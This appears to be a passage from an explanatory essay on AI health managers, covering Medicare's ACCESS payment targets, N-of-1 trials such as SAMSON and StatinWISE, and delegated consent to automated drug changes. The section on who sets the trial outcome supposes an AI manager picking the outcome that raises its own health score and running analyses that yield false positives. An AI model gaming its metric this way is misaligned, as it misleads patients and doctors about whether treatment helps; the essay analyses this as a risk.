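What these companies build next will depend partly on what they can get paid for. In July 2026, Medicare, the US government's insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, began a ten-year experiment called ACCESS. It pays organisations to manage chronic illness with technology, and full payment depends on results. Payerchin (2026), in *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*, reports that 160 organisations were accepted for the launch, including online clinics, makers of wearable devices and app developers. Insurers covering 165 million people have promised to adopt similar payments.

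Officials describe the results as health outcomes, but many of them are biomarkers. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, from the agency that runs Medicare, sets these targets for people with diabetes, kidney disease or artery disease:

| Biomarker | Final value that counts as success | Or this improvement over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 130 mmHg | Down 15 mmHg |
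| LDL cholesterol, if it or another blood fat is abnormal | Below 100 mg/dL, or 70 with artery disease | Down 30 mg/dL |
| HbA1c, in people with diabetes | Below 7.5% | Down 1 percentage point |
| Weight | Body mass index below 30, with no more than 5% gained | Down 5% |

A similar set applies to people at an earlier stage, such as those with high blood pressure alone. There are no payments for avoiding a heart attack, a stroke or a death. For the other two groups of patients, payment does depend on clinical outcomes. Patients with chronic pain report their pain and function, and those with depression or anxiety answer questionnaires about their symptoms. These outcomes are available within a year because patients can report how they feel.

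CMS requires organisations to report kidney function for people with diabetes or kidney disease, but it sets no target because doctors don't agree on what a good one would be.

Suppose Marta were 65 and joined. Her HbA1c of 7.4% already passes, so nobody would earn more by lowering it to 6%. This is a better incentive than her health score, which would rise by 14 points for the same reduction. Her LDL of 172 would have to fall only to 142, although the US threshold for someone with diabetes is under 70. The agency says such minimum improvements are not the final goal, and the next year's target starts from the new reading. A company that did the minimum each year would need three years to get her below 100.

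The targets have no lower limits, so a patient with an HbA1c of 5.5% would meet the glucose target even if their glucose dropped dangerously every night. An older person who feels faint at a systolic pressure of 95 would also meet the blood pressure target. The measures that determine payment do not include severe low glucose.

The payment rules add some pressure to meet the targets. The yearly amount for a new patient in this group is $420, of which Medicare pays $336 and the patient normally owes the rest. Medicare withholds half of its share until the year is over. An organisation gets Medicare's full share if at least 50% of its patients meet every target that applies to them. Below 50%, the payment shrinks in proportion, down to a minimum of half, according to CMS's *Request for Applications*. An organisation with 1,000 new patients would receive $336,000 from Medicare if 500 of them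 met all their targets, $268,800 if 400 did, and $168,000 if 250 or fewer did. Each additional success would add $672 between 250 and 500 and nothing beyond 500.

The organisation earns no more for a patient who meets three of the four targets than for one who meets none. If each patient has an independent 80% chance of meeting each target, only 41% will meet all four. The organisation gains most by concentrating on patients who are one target short, even if others are more likely to have a stroke. However, measuring improvement from each person's starting point reduces the temptation to turn away people with very high readings, as the agency intends.

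Organisations may also have some freedom over timing. They can submit final readings for these patients up to 90 days before the year ends, and a success still counts if the patient later gets worse. Because blood pressure varies from day to day, an organisation could improve its results by choosing which reading to submit. Suppose a patient's true average is 133, and daily measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of 6. One measurement has a 31% chance of being below 130. If the organisation measured on five days and submitted the lowest reading, the chance would be 84%, with no change in the patient's health.

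Several safeguards make cheating harder. Blood pressure readings have to come from an upper-arm cuff that transmits them itself, each submission must average at least three readings, and nobody may type in a value. The agency can ask for device logs and take money back. Companies with no financial connection to the organisation bill separately for drugs and laboratory tests, so the organisation doesn't profit from prescribing more.

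Other rules protect patients from overtreatment. A doctor must take responsibility for care, and the care must follow recognised guidelines. The agency will check insurance claims and submitted readings for signs of overtreatment, and can remove organisations that persist in it. Frail people aged 81 and over can't join, nor can people with severe heart failure or advanced kidney disease. These rules are sensible and cover some of the people tight targets are most likely to hurt. But monitoring can detect overtreatment only after a pattern has appeared, and a frail 79-year-old can still enrol.

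Medicare could also test whether improving the biomarkers leads to better health. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS may randomly assign a small share of people who try to enrol to a control group that receives ordinary care. Medicare's records already include hospital stays and deaths. If the control group had 10,000 people, the comparison could detect fairly modest differences in strokes or emergency visits for low glucose. No trial of a consumer health product has been large enough to do that.

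The programme is growing before any such result is available. It assesses patients after 12 months, so the first full results can't arrive before the summer of 2027. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CMS announced new groups for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use and stopping smoking, starting in spring 2027. By November, Medicare was sending beneficiaries letters about the programme, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a notice from NCPA, an association of US pharmacists.

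Quitting smoking is an easy result to reward because it clearly saves lives. Choosing what to reward in heart failure takes more care. In a 1991 trial of 1,088 patients, the drug milrinone raised deaths by 28%, even though it makes a failing heart pump harder, which had seemed like the right change.

### Earlier payment targets for blood glucose

Health systems have rewarded low HbA1c before. In 2006, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which rates US health plans, adopted a measure of how many patients with diabetes had an HbA1c below 7%. Two years later, the ACCORD trial reported more deaths in its intensive-treatment group. The committee then added a looser measure of below 8% and restricted the 7% measure to a group that excluded people aged 65 and over and people with cardiovascular disease.

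Britain's payment scheme for family doctors instead tightened its HbA1c target from 7.5% to 7% in 2009, after ACCORD's results were known, but returned to 7.5% in 2011. ACCESS also uses 7.5%, and accepts a fall from, say, 9.5% to 8.5%. ACCESS's target is much less likely than the 2006 measure to push doctors towards the kind of treatment that ACCORD tested.

Changing a measure doesn't necessarily change treatment. Using US survey data from 2001 to 2010, Kasia Lipska and colleagues found that 55% of older adults with diabetes whose HbA1c was below 7% were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, the drugs most likely to cause low blood glucose. People in poor health were about as likely to be treated this tightly as healthy people.

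The British scheme, which began in 2004 and also paid doctors to meet blood pressure and cholesterol targets, is the best evidence on whether such payments save lives. Andrew Ryan and colleagues (2016) compared deaths in the UK with those in other rich countries up to 2010. For the conditions the scheme targeted, the UK had about 4 fewer deaths per 100,000 people each year than expected, but the confidence interval ran from 8 fewer to 1 more. The payments may have saved some lives, or they may have had little effect because most British doctors were already close to the targets when the payments began.

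## What can a randomised trial in one patient catch, and what does it miss?

An AI health manager can also run an N-of-1 trial, a randomised trial in one patient, by switching its user's treatment on and off in random order and comparing the results. The trial could show Marta whether a drug lowers her blood pressure or makes her legs ache, which trials in other people can't settle, but it can't show whether the drug will shorten her life.

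### How the trial works

Doctors routinely try a drug on a patient and see what happens. Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues objected in *Determining Optimal Therapy* (1986) that this is very susceptible to bias. People tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, so many would have improved without the drug. The paper proposed randomised trials in individual patients instead.

The idea came from a man with poorly controlled asthma. *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) describes how he alternated between theophylline, one of his asthma drugs, and a placebo, while keeping a diary of his symptoms. He stopped after two pairs of periods because it seemed obvious that he was much worse on theophylline. Without it, his asthma stayed under better control on a lower dose of steroids. If the drug had no effect, he would still have felt worse on it in both pairs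 a quarter of the time by chance, so the size of the difference and the lasting improvement are better evidence than the number of pairs.

Suppose Marta is considering a blood pressure drug. Her trial would have five steps:

1. Marta and her doctor choose the outcome, such as her average systolic pressure at home. They also fix the number of periods and the reasons for stopping early.
2. A pharmacist prepares identical capsules of drug and placebo. For each pair of periods, a coin toss decides which comes first.
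3. Marta takes the capsules and measures her blood pressure every day. Neither she nor her doctor knows which capsules she is taking.
4. After each switch, she leaves a gap without treatment, called a washout, or ignores the first days of readings. This limits carryover, an effect of one period that persists into the next.
5. The software subtracts the placebo average from the drug average in each pair, then averages the differences.

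The coin tosses make it simple to check how easily chance could produce the result. A drug that does nothing has a 1 in 16 chance of beating the placebo in all four pairs, and a 1 in 32 chance of doing so in all five if there are five pairs.

The method suits a stable, chronic condition and a treatment that starts and stops working quickly. *Two‐Arm Crossover Randomized Controlled Trial Versus Meta‐Analysis of N‐of‐1 Studies* adds that the treatment should relieve symptoms while the patient takes it, rather than permanently change the disease. Otherwise, the comparison can be badly wrong. Suppose a drug lowers Marta's blood pressure by 10 mmHg, but the effect takes a week to get halfway to its full size and a week to halve after she stops. If she alternated between two weeks on the drug and two weeks off, and compared the last day of each period, she would see a difference of only 6 mmHg.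 Four-week periods would show a difference of 8.8 mmHg, but the trial would take twice as long.

Researchers have seldom used the method for the conditions Marta's manager focuses on. Mirza and colleagues summarise a review of 100 published N-of-1 studies. Of these, 27 concerned the nervous system and 20 the muscles, bones and joints, but only 4 concerned the circulation and 2 hormones, nutrition or metabolism.

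CENT, a reporting standard published in 2015, sets out what a report of a randomised trial in one patient should contain. *N-of-1 trials*, an overview of the method, lists the number and length of the periods, any washout, how the researchers randomised the order and dealt with carryover, and any departure from the plan. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), the updated standard for randomised trials generally, recommends using CENT until it is aligned with the new version. Compliance has been poor. In the studies that Mirza and colleagues discuss, 64% of reports didn't state whether anyone had checked for harmful effects. An AI health manager could easily fill in such a checklist.

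### How many periods it takes

Suppose Marta's average systolic pressure varies from one two-week period to the next with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, even on the same treatment. With *k* pairs of periods, the standard error of the drug's estimated effect (the typical size of its chance error) is 6 × √(2/*k*) mmHg.

With 4 pairs, which take 16 weeks, the standard error is 4.2 mmHg, so a drug that truly lowers her pressure by 5 mmHg would have about a one in eight chance of appearing not to lower it. With 18 pairs, the standard error falls to 2.0 mmHg, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5.6 mmHg. But 18 pairs take 72 weeks, and few people would alternate between a drug and a placebo for that long.

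Taking readings more often adds less information than the number of readings suggests. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025), in *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*, explain that one person's successive measurements are often correlated, which makes ordinary tests such as the t-test unsuitable. If the correlation between one day's reading and the next is 0.5, 14 daily readings contain about as much information as 5 independent ones. Software that treated them as 14 independent readings would greatly understate the uncertainty in its results. Extra readings also wouldn't remove the effect of a stressful fortnight at work, which raises all of them together.

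### Statins and muscle pain

Statins would probably be the most useful drugs for Marta, but many people stop taking them because of aches or tiredness. Trials with more than 80,000 participants found no sign that statins cause more symptoms than a placebo, but that does little to reassure someone whose legs hurt. Two British research groups therefore ran N-of-1 trials in people who blamed statins for their symptoms.

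*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports on SAMSON, a trial that enrolled 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Each person received twelve bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four contained the statin atorvastatin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants used an app to score their symptoms every day from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). Forty-nine completed the year.

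The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The placebo raised the score by about 90% as much as the statin did. The nocebo effect, which is harm that comes from expecting harm, explained nearly all the extra symptoms. The researchers needed the months with empty bottles to distinguish this effect from aches that were there all along.

Doctors often suspect a drug if symptoms fade soon after a patient stops it, but in SAMSON this didn't show whether the statin was the cause. Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped the statin, and on 60% of the occasions when they stopped the placebo. An AI health manager that paused Marta's statin and saw her aches disappear would probably blame the statin. Even if it randomised the pauses, it could still be wrong, because without a matching placebo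 Marta would know when she was taking the drug.

SAMSON's planned main analysis did not give a usable result. The researchers had intended to calculate each person's nocebo ratio, which is the rise in symptoms on placebo divided by the rise on the statin. Some people's symptoms barely rose on the statin, or even fell, so their ratios were very large or negative. Someone who scored 10 without tablets, 14 on placebo and 10.5 on the statin would have a ratio of 8. The individual ratios averaged 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62 to 67. On an independent statistician's advice, Howard and colleagues pooled the scores before dividing, and they report both results. A health manager that summarised each user's trial as a ratio would have the same problem.

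Six months after the SAMSON trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again. This is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group to show how many would have restarted without it. It also enrolled only people whose symptoms had started within two weeks of taking a statin, so it provides little evidence about side effects that take longer to appear.

The other trial, StatinWISE, was larger and had longer periods. Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, randomly assigned 200 people to sequences of six two-month periods, three on atorvastatin and three on placebo. To limit carryover, participants scored their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 only in the last week of each period. Among the 151 people with enough data, the average score was 0.11 points lower on the statin (confidence interval from 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher). On average,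 therefore, these participants had no worse muscle symptoms on the statin than on placebo. But if one person in 20 had truly become 2 points worse on the statin, the average would have risen by only 0.1, an increase the trial could not rule out.

Herrett and colleagues also gave 113 people their own results. Seventeen of them (15%) had scored at least one point higher on the statin and were told that it might be contributing to their symptoms. Some of them may have been sensitive to statins. But if a person's two-month scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, 15% of people would score that much higher on the statin even if statins affected nobody. The individual results were therefore much less certain than the group result.

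Eighty of the trial's 200 participants withdrew, about as many during placebo periods as during statin periods. Of the 113 who received their results, 99 found the trial helpful and 74 had restarted statins or intended to.

### Do patients do better after their own trial?

The evidence that N-of-1 trials improve health is weak, even though knowing which treatment works better should help a patient choose it. The most relevant test is PREEMPT, reported in *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials* (Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), which randomly assigned 215 people with chronic muscle or joint pain to an N-of-1 trial or to usual care. Those in the N-of-1 group worked with their clinician to choose two pain treatments to compare. A phone app reminded them which one to take, and they used it to report their pain and side effects each day.

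After six months, pain interfered with daily life slightly less in the N-of-1 group, by 1.36 points on a scale from 41 to 78. The confidence interval ran from 2.91 points better to 0.19 worse, so the difference could be due to chance. Patients in the N-of-1 group did report being more involved in decisions about their medication, which is valuable but separate from pain relief.

The effect may be small partly because some pairs of treatments work about equally well, so choosing the better one gains little. Patients also don't always follow their results. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* examined 87 people who finished their PREEMPT trial and found that their preferences changed, but not always in the expected direction. Mirza and colleagues report similar findings from an Australian service that ran N-of-1 trials by post and telephone. A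 year later, treatment matched the trial's result in about 70% of trials for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, 45% for osteoarthritis and 32% for nerve pain.

Guyatt's university set up a service that completed 57 trials within two years. Of these, 88% gave a definite answer, and 39% led the doctor to change the treatment plan. But the service closed because doctors lost interest. Preparing matching placebos was too much work for many pharmacists, and doctors had little time to write questionnaires and review the results.

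Software can do much of the doctors' part. *Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care* tested largely automated personalised trials, with online recruitment and recorded exercises, in 212 people. Participants were highly satisfied, but the researchers concluded that more of them needed to adopt the recommendations from their own trials. Stress exercises don't require a pharmacist, but testing drugs properly through a consumer app would still require someone to make the placebos.

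### Telling a personal response from noise

Personalised medicine owes much of its appeal to the belief that a drug works well in some people and not in others. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, warns that this apparent difference is often noise. In one trial, 71 patients tried two doses of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 only to the higher dose. The other eight responded only to the lower dose, which makes little sense if response is a fixed trait. It is more likely that the same person responds on one occasion and not on another.

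Senn's other example is a headache drug. If 50% of people are free of pain after two hours on a placebo and 60% on paracetamol, paracetamol might work for everybody 60% of the time, or for 60% of people every time. A trial that treats each person once gives the same result either way. Finding out who benefits would be worthwhile only in the second case. To distinguish the two, researchers have to give the same person each treatment more than once, so Senn recommends more N-of-1 trials.

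This problem affects personalised diet advice based on glucose sensors. In *Imprecision nutrition?*, Hengist, Ong and colleagues (2025) gave 30 adults without diabetes, who were living in a research unit, the same meals about a week apart. They recorded 1,189 responses, measuring how far glucose rose above its starting level over two hours.

When a person ate the same meal twice, the two readings often differed widely, by up to about 30 mg/dL in either direction. On a scale from 0 (responses don't repeat at all) to 1 (they repeat exactly), one brand of sensor scored 0.28 and the other 0.17. Readings after identical meals varied about as much as readings after different meals. One high reading would therefore give an app little basis for telling Marta to avoid porridge.

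*Interpreting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Through Metabolic Physiology* notes that average glucose after a meal and the overall shape of the glucose response generally repeat well, while the time of the peak and the area under the curve vary more. Hengist and colleagues used the area under the curve, so their results may not apply to every measure an app could use.

Repeating meals would solve much of the problem. The spread that Hengist and colleagues report implies that one person's glucose response to a given meal has a standard deviation of about 11 mg/dL. Testing two breakfasts in 19 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 mg/dL between them, by the same formula as for blood pressure. This would take only 38 days, because each period lasts one morning. But the result would apply only to those two breakfasts, and would not show that a smaller glucose rise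 is better for someone without diabetes.

Even careful repetition may reveal little difference in how people respond. In *Are there interindividual differences in the reactive hypoglycaemia response to breakfast?* (2024), 12 healthy young men ate the same breakfast on two mornings and fasted on two others. Their glucose was lower on average two hours after eating than when they fasted, but the researchers detected no meaningful differences between the men's responses. With only 12 participants, they could not rule out fairly large differences.

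### What the method catches

A well-run N-of-1 trial is good at detecting a drug that isn't working in a particular person, or one that causes prompt side effects. A placebo shows how much of an improvement comes from expectation. Random order guards against mistaking regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high reading to be followed by a more ordinary one, for a drug effect. In SAMSON, for instance, a fixed schedule kept people from stopping the statin only in bad months and restarting it only in good ones.

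Repeatedly starting and stopping a treatment also exposes some faulty readings, such as the jumps in Geoffrey Fowler's recorded heart rate when he changed watches. A real treatment effect should change heart rate each time the treatment starts or stops, whereas a new watch changes the reading only once.

Randomisation doesn't remove a measurement error that differs between treatments. Hutchins, Betts and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous glucose monitor overestimates glycemia*, found that the monitors read too high, by an amount that varied with the person and what they had consumed. A trial comparing two breakfasts could therefore favour the one after which the monitor overestimates glucose less, and repeating the trial would make the wrong answer look more certain. The remedy is to check some readings with a different method, such as a blood sample.

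### What the method misses

The table shows how long a trial in one person would need to run to have an 80% chance of detecting various effects. The standard deviations for LDL and HbA1c are invented. The calculations treat the size of the chance variation as known beforehand, so they underestimate the time needed.

| Effect in one person | Standard deviation between periods | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
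| A statin lowers LDL by 69 mg/dL | 12 mg/dL | 12 weeks (1 pair of six-week periods) |
| One breakfast raises glucose by 10 mg/dL less than another | 11 mg/dL | 38 days (19 pairs of one-day periods) |
| A drug lowers systolic pressure by 5.6 mmHg | 6 mmHg | 72 weeks (18 pairs of two-week periods) |
| A drug lowers HbA1c by 0.3 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points | 168 weeks (7 pairs of 12-week periods) |
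| Voxelotor raises pain crises from 0.58 to 1.10 a year | Crises assumed to occur at random | About 98 years (49 on each treatment) |

The crisis rates come from the HOPE Kids 2 trial, in which the sickle cell drug voxelotor raised children's haemoglobin. A trial in one child could have confirmed this rise within months, but it could not have run long enough to detect the extra crises.

A randomised trial in one patient is poor at detecting whether a drug raises the risk of death, because death happens only once and ends the trial. Suppose Marta is a heart attack survivor in 1988, taking one of the heart rhythm drugs tested in the CAST trial. She thinks the drug is equally likely to be harmless or as dangerous as CAST later showed. In CAST, about 92% of patients on the drugs survived the average ten months of follow-up, compared with 97% on placebo. If Marta survives ten months, the probability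 that her drug is dangerous falls only from 50% to 49%. Surviving therefore gives her almost no evidence about the drug, and if she dies, she can't use the evidence.

Detecting a difference of that size takes about 400 people in each group. Two participants died in StatinWISE, one while taking the statin and the other after treatment had ended. The researchers attributed neither death to the statin, but two deaths are too few to show much about its effect on mortality.

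An N-of-1 trial that measured extra heartbeats would not have protected the patients in CAST either. They had all passed its run-in, which tested whether the drugs suppressed those beats. The run-in had no placebo, so it was less rigorous than an N-of-1 trial, but an N-of-1 trial would have reached the same conclusion because the drugs did suppress the beats.

Almost every randomised trial in one patient would also miss very rare harms, however carefully someone ran it. For example, Herrett and colleagues cite an estimate that statins cause a serious muscle disease in about 1 in 10,000 people treated each year.

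Comparing drug and placebo periods can miss slow, cumulative harm. Suppose a drug permanently removes a little of Marta's kidney function every week she takes it. The loss persists through the placebo periods, so her readings look similar on drug and placebo while both get steadily worse. Software could detect the decline, but it couldn't tell from her data alone whether the drug, her diabetes or her age caused it.

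### Pooling trials from many people

An AI health manager with thousands of users could pool their trials. If 100 children had each spent six months on voxelotor and six on placebo, their combined time on each treatment would have been about the 49 years needed (see table). Pooling can also reveal side effects that the main biomarker doesn't reflect. With four pairs of periods in each of 20 people, the standard error for blood pressure would fall from 4.2 to just under 1 mmHg, if the drug affects everyone about equally. Sixteen weeks would then be enough to detect the 5.4 mmHg rise that torcetrapib caused, if blood pressure was measured, but not to show that the drug increased deaths.

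Other people's results can improve the estimate for one person. Suppose a drug lowers systolic pressure by 8 mmHg on average, and its true effect varies between patients with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg. Marta completes four pairs and sees no effect, with a standard error of 4.2 mmHg. Bayesian analysis weights each source by its precision, so the other patients' results get two-thirds of the weight here. The best estimate for Marta is a fall of 5.3 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 2.4 mmHg. If she had seen no effect after 18 pairs, her own data would count for more, and the estimate would be a fall of only 2.5 mmHg.

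This borrowing keeps software from overreacting to a few noisy weeks, but it also makes the software slower to notice if Marta really is unusual. The result depends heavily on how much patients truly differ (3 mmHg in the example). To measure that, researchers need trials in which many people take both drug and placebo more than once. *Response heterogeneity* notes that such trials are rare because they are often too long, expensive or unethical.

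### Letting software choose the next treatment

In an ordinary N-of-1 trial, the patient spends half the time on the worse treatment. Adaptive designs try to reduce that time. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes one such design, Thompson sampling, which assigns each treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933, hoping for "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

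Suppose Marta has tried two sleep treatments for four weeks each. She slept well in three of the weeks on treatment A and in one of the weeks on treatment B. If the software started with no preference, it would now calculate a 90% probability that A is better, and choose A for the next week with that probability. But even if both treatments gave her a 50% chance of a good week, one would have at least two more good weeks than the other in 29% of such trials.

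Favouring one treatment also makes the comparison less precise. With ten periods, a split of nine to one gives a standard error 67% larger than an even split. It can also bias the result. If the software mostly chooses A from June onwards and Marta's blood pressure falls every summer, A will look more effective than it is. *Bayesian adaptive N-of-1 trials for estimating population and individual treatment effects* (Senarathne, Overstall and McGree, 2019) instead chooses each treatment for how much it will reveal about the treatments' effects. The paper recommends this as an efficient design after comparing it with ordinary randomisation and with a multi-armed bandit, the family of methods that includes Thompson sampling.

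Neither approach helps if the outcome is a misleading biomarker. If CAST had used Thompson sampling to reduce extra heartbeats, it would have moved patients onto encainide or flecainide faster than ordinary randomisation, and more of them would probably have died.

### Adding symptoms and deaths

A designer could require a treatment to pass a test of symptoms as well as of the biomarker. Marta's manager would then keep a blood pressure drug only if her pressure fell and she felt no worse. This is an easy and sensible addition, and it would catch a drug that made her dizzy. But if a trial has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer on each outcome independently, it has only a 64% chance of getting both right, so it would have to run longer to be as reliable. Checking symptoms also would not have helped in CAST, where they gave no warning of the deaths.

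To detect fatal harms, a company would have to link its users' treatment records to death registries. Even that would not be enough if users kept switching treatments. If a drug took six months to cause a fatal heart attack and users switched between drug and placebo every two weeks, about half the resulting deaths would occur during placebo periods, so comparing deaths in the drug and placebo periods would show no difference.

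The company would need to keep users on one treatment for much longer. It could begin with short personal trials, select the users whose biomarker improved, and then randomly assign them to continue the drug or take a placebo for several years. CAST had much the same structure. Suppose 1% of users die each year on placebo and 1.2% on the drug. Detecting that difference within a year takes about 43,000 people in each group, so a company with 100,000 suitable users would have just enough. But this would be an ordinary large trial, and the personal trials would only select its participants.

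### Who sets the outcome when the optimizer runs the trial?

Some researchers want to use N-of-1 trials to check the many treatment ideas that AI models already generate. In *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026) propose that a large AI model rank the treatments most likely to help a person and estimate its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is high, the system would run an N-of-1 trial, possibly an adaptive one. They cite models that were good at predicting patients' responses to schizophrenia treatment in one trial but did no better than chance in other trials of the same treatments. An N-of-1 trial would catch this kind of failure, at least for symptoms that change quickly.

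Their paper proposes the combined system but doesn't test it on patients. In *A novel therapeutic regimen based on the constrained-disorder principles*, Vaknin-Dembinsky, Hurvitz and colleagues did use an AI algorithm to guide random variation in how people with multiple sclerosis took an approved drug. They concluded that this was feasible and safe, but that the data could not show whether it worked. The patients all knew what they were taking, and one of the researchers founded a company called Oberon Sciences.

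Konigorski and colleagues give pain ratings as an example of an outcome, and these suit a patient well. But for comparing different ways the system could talk to a user, they suggest measuring satisfaction, task success and engagement. A company may value engagement because it keeps people subscribed, whether or not they get healthier.

If Marta's AI health manager chose which outcome the trial measured, it would probably choose her health score, since its only instruction is to raise that score. A perfectly randomised trial could then prove that a drug raises her score without showing whether it helps her. Marta and her doctor might trust the drug more than they should because the trial was carefully designed.

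Software that controls the analysis can also produce false positives without any intention to deceive. If it tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect" of a useless treatment. If it follows a single outcome but tests it after each of ten pairs of treatment periods, stopping at the first significant result, the chance is about 19%. It could also choose periods too short for a slow side effect to appear.

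These problems have a fairly simple remedy. Before the first dose, Marta and her doctor should choose the outcomes, including at least one that matters to her directly, and record them with the trial's length and stopping rule. A separate program that is not rewarded for a higher score should then analyse the results. The manager can still suggest treatments, send reminders and collect readings, the tasks that took up so much of doctors' time in the earlier services.

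## What can a person consent to when handing over control?

Marta can reasonably agree in advance to let an AI health manager change her drugs if she knows what goal it pursues, which drugs and doses it may use, and how to stop it. This delegated consent can't cover "whatever raises my score", because that might include drugs she hasn't been told about and harms nobody has discovered.

### How delegation strains informed consent

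Medical ethicists usually divide informed consent into parts, as Tom Beauchamp and James Childress do in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Four of them matter here. A doctor offering Marta a statin tells her what it does and what could go wrong (disclosure), and she grasps this well enough to weigh it (understanding). Nobody pressures or manipulates her (voluntariness), and she then permits this particular treatment (authorisation).

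Delegation is the hardest thing to authorise, because Marta would be permitting acts that nobody has chosen yet. If the software can raise, lower or keep the dose of each of three drugs every week, it has 27 options each time and about 10⁷⁴ possible sequences of decisions in a year. No doctor could describe them all. But if each drug has four settings, from none to the highest dose, Marta can end up on only 64 combinations, and a doctor could check them all for dangerous interactions before she agreed.

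Disclosure also gets harder. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, British doctors have had to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. For an automated system, that should include how often it makes mistakes and what information it lacks. For an untested combination of drugs, the honest disclosure may be that nobody knows the risk.

Marta may fully understand "keep LDL below 70" and still not realise that a drug can harm her without affecting her LDL. Her choice is also less voluntary if an insurer charges her more for refusing, or if she would otherwise have to wait three months for a doctor.

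Medicine already uses a modest form of delegated consent. In a British trial published in 2010, Richard McManus and colleagues randomly assigned 527 people with poorly controlled blood pressure to usual care or to a plan for adjusting their own treatment. Patients on the plan agreed two drug changes with their family doctor in advance. If their home readings stayed too high for two months in a row, they requested the next change without another appointment. After a year, systolic pressure had fallen by 17.6 mmHg in patients on the plan and by 12.2 mmHg in those receiving usual care. Software could follow the same plan, and the patient would know every drug it might use.

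### Five separate agreements

An "I agree" button would combine at least five questions that Marta might answer differently.

A patient might accept the goal of lowering her LDL cholesterol but reject the health score, which doesn't count how well she feels. Agreeing to a goal also doesn't mean agreeing to every way of reaching it. She might accept a statin but refuse an injection, or accept diet advice but refuse any automatic change to her drugs.

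Software updates raise a third question, because they can change what Marta agreed to even if the agreement's wording stays the same. The FDA addresses a similar problem with AI medical devices by letting manufacturers describe in advance which changes they plan to make and how they will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan may need a new review. Marta's agreement could similarly allow a better filter for faulty sensor readings to be installed automatically but require her permission for a new drug or target.

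A patient should consent separately to how her data is used. Letting software read her blood tests to set a dose is different from letting a company train its next product on them. People already give broad consent for research on stored blood samples without knowing which studies will use them. That is a poor precedent for drug changes, which can cause physical harm, such as a stroke, that research on a stored sample can't.

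The terms for ending the arrangement are easy to neglect and may be the most important for safety. If Marta had coronary disease and her software had put her on a beta-blocker to slow her heart, stopping the drug suddenly could cause chest pain or even a heart attack. A stop button should therefore end the software's power to make changes, leave her current doses unchanged and alert her doctor. Marta should also know before she starts that stopping some treatments reverses much of their benefit. In a trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, people regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost in the year after stopping it.

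### The case for handing over control

Bryan Johnson, the entrepreneur who publishes his biomarkers, says an algorithm directs his regimen. Measurements and research determine what he eats and when he sleeps, regardless of what he wants at the time. In February 2026 he offered other people a similar service called Immortals, which costs $1 million a year and includes an assistant named BryanAI.

Bryan Johnson has a reasonable argument for handing over control. He used to overeat at night, against his own intentions, and blamed a version of himself he called "Evening Bryan". He decided that Evening Bryan would no longer have any say over food. Someone who repeatedly breaks a resolution at 10 p.m. isn't obviously freer than someone who makes the decision once, when calm and rested, and has a system carry it out.

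Philosophers call such an arrangement a Ulysses contract. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. The philosopher Jon Elster made the story a standard example of rational self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses's consent was unusually well informed because he knew the danger, exactly what his crew would do, and that they would untie him once the ship had passed.

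Some people want this kind of arrangement for their own medical care. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked people in the UK with bipolar disorder about directives that would let doctors treat them during a future episode even if they objected at the time. Of the 565 who gave written answers, 463 (82%) supported the idea, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

Self-binding can also change behaviour. Xavier Giné and colleagues (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, but smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a randomly chosen comparison group. This modestly supports Johnson's view, although it concerns quitting smoking rather than improving a biomarker.

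The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder case, in which a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land signs a document giving it to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals as he ages, so he asks his wife never to let him revoke it. If he wants the land back when he is older, it isn't clear that his earlier wishes should prevail. Marta at 58 may care most about living to 90. If at 70 she would rather enjoy her food, that may be a considered change of mind, and software would be wrong to treat it as a lapse.

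Ulysses contracts are therefore a good model for helping people resist brief temptations, but a bad one for deciding how they can leave the programme. Marta could sensibly set a 24-hour delay on loosening her diet plan, but a refusal to take a drug should take effect at once.

### Objections to handing over control

Software with a fixed goal also fixes how to weigh length of life against enjoyment of it. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this objection in 2019 to IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments for doctors. If the ranking favours longer survival, it builds in a value that some patients don't share, since they may care more about avoiding suffering.

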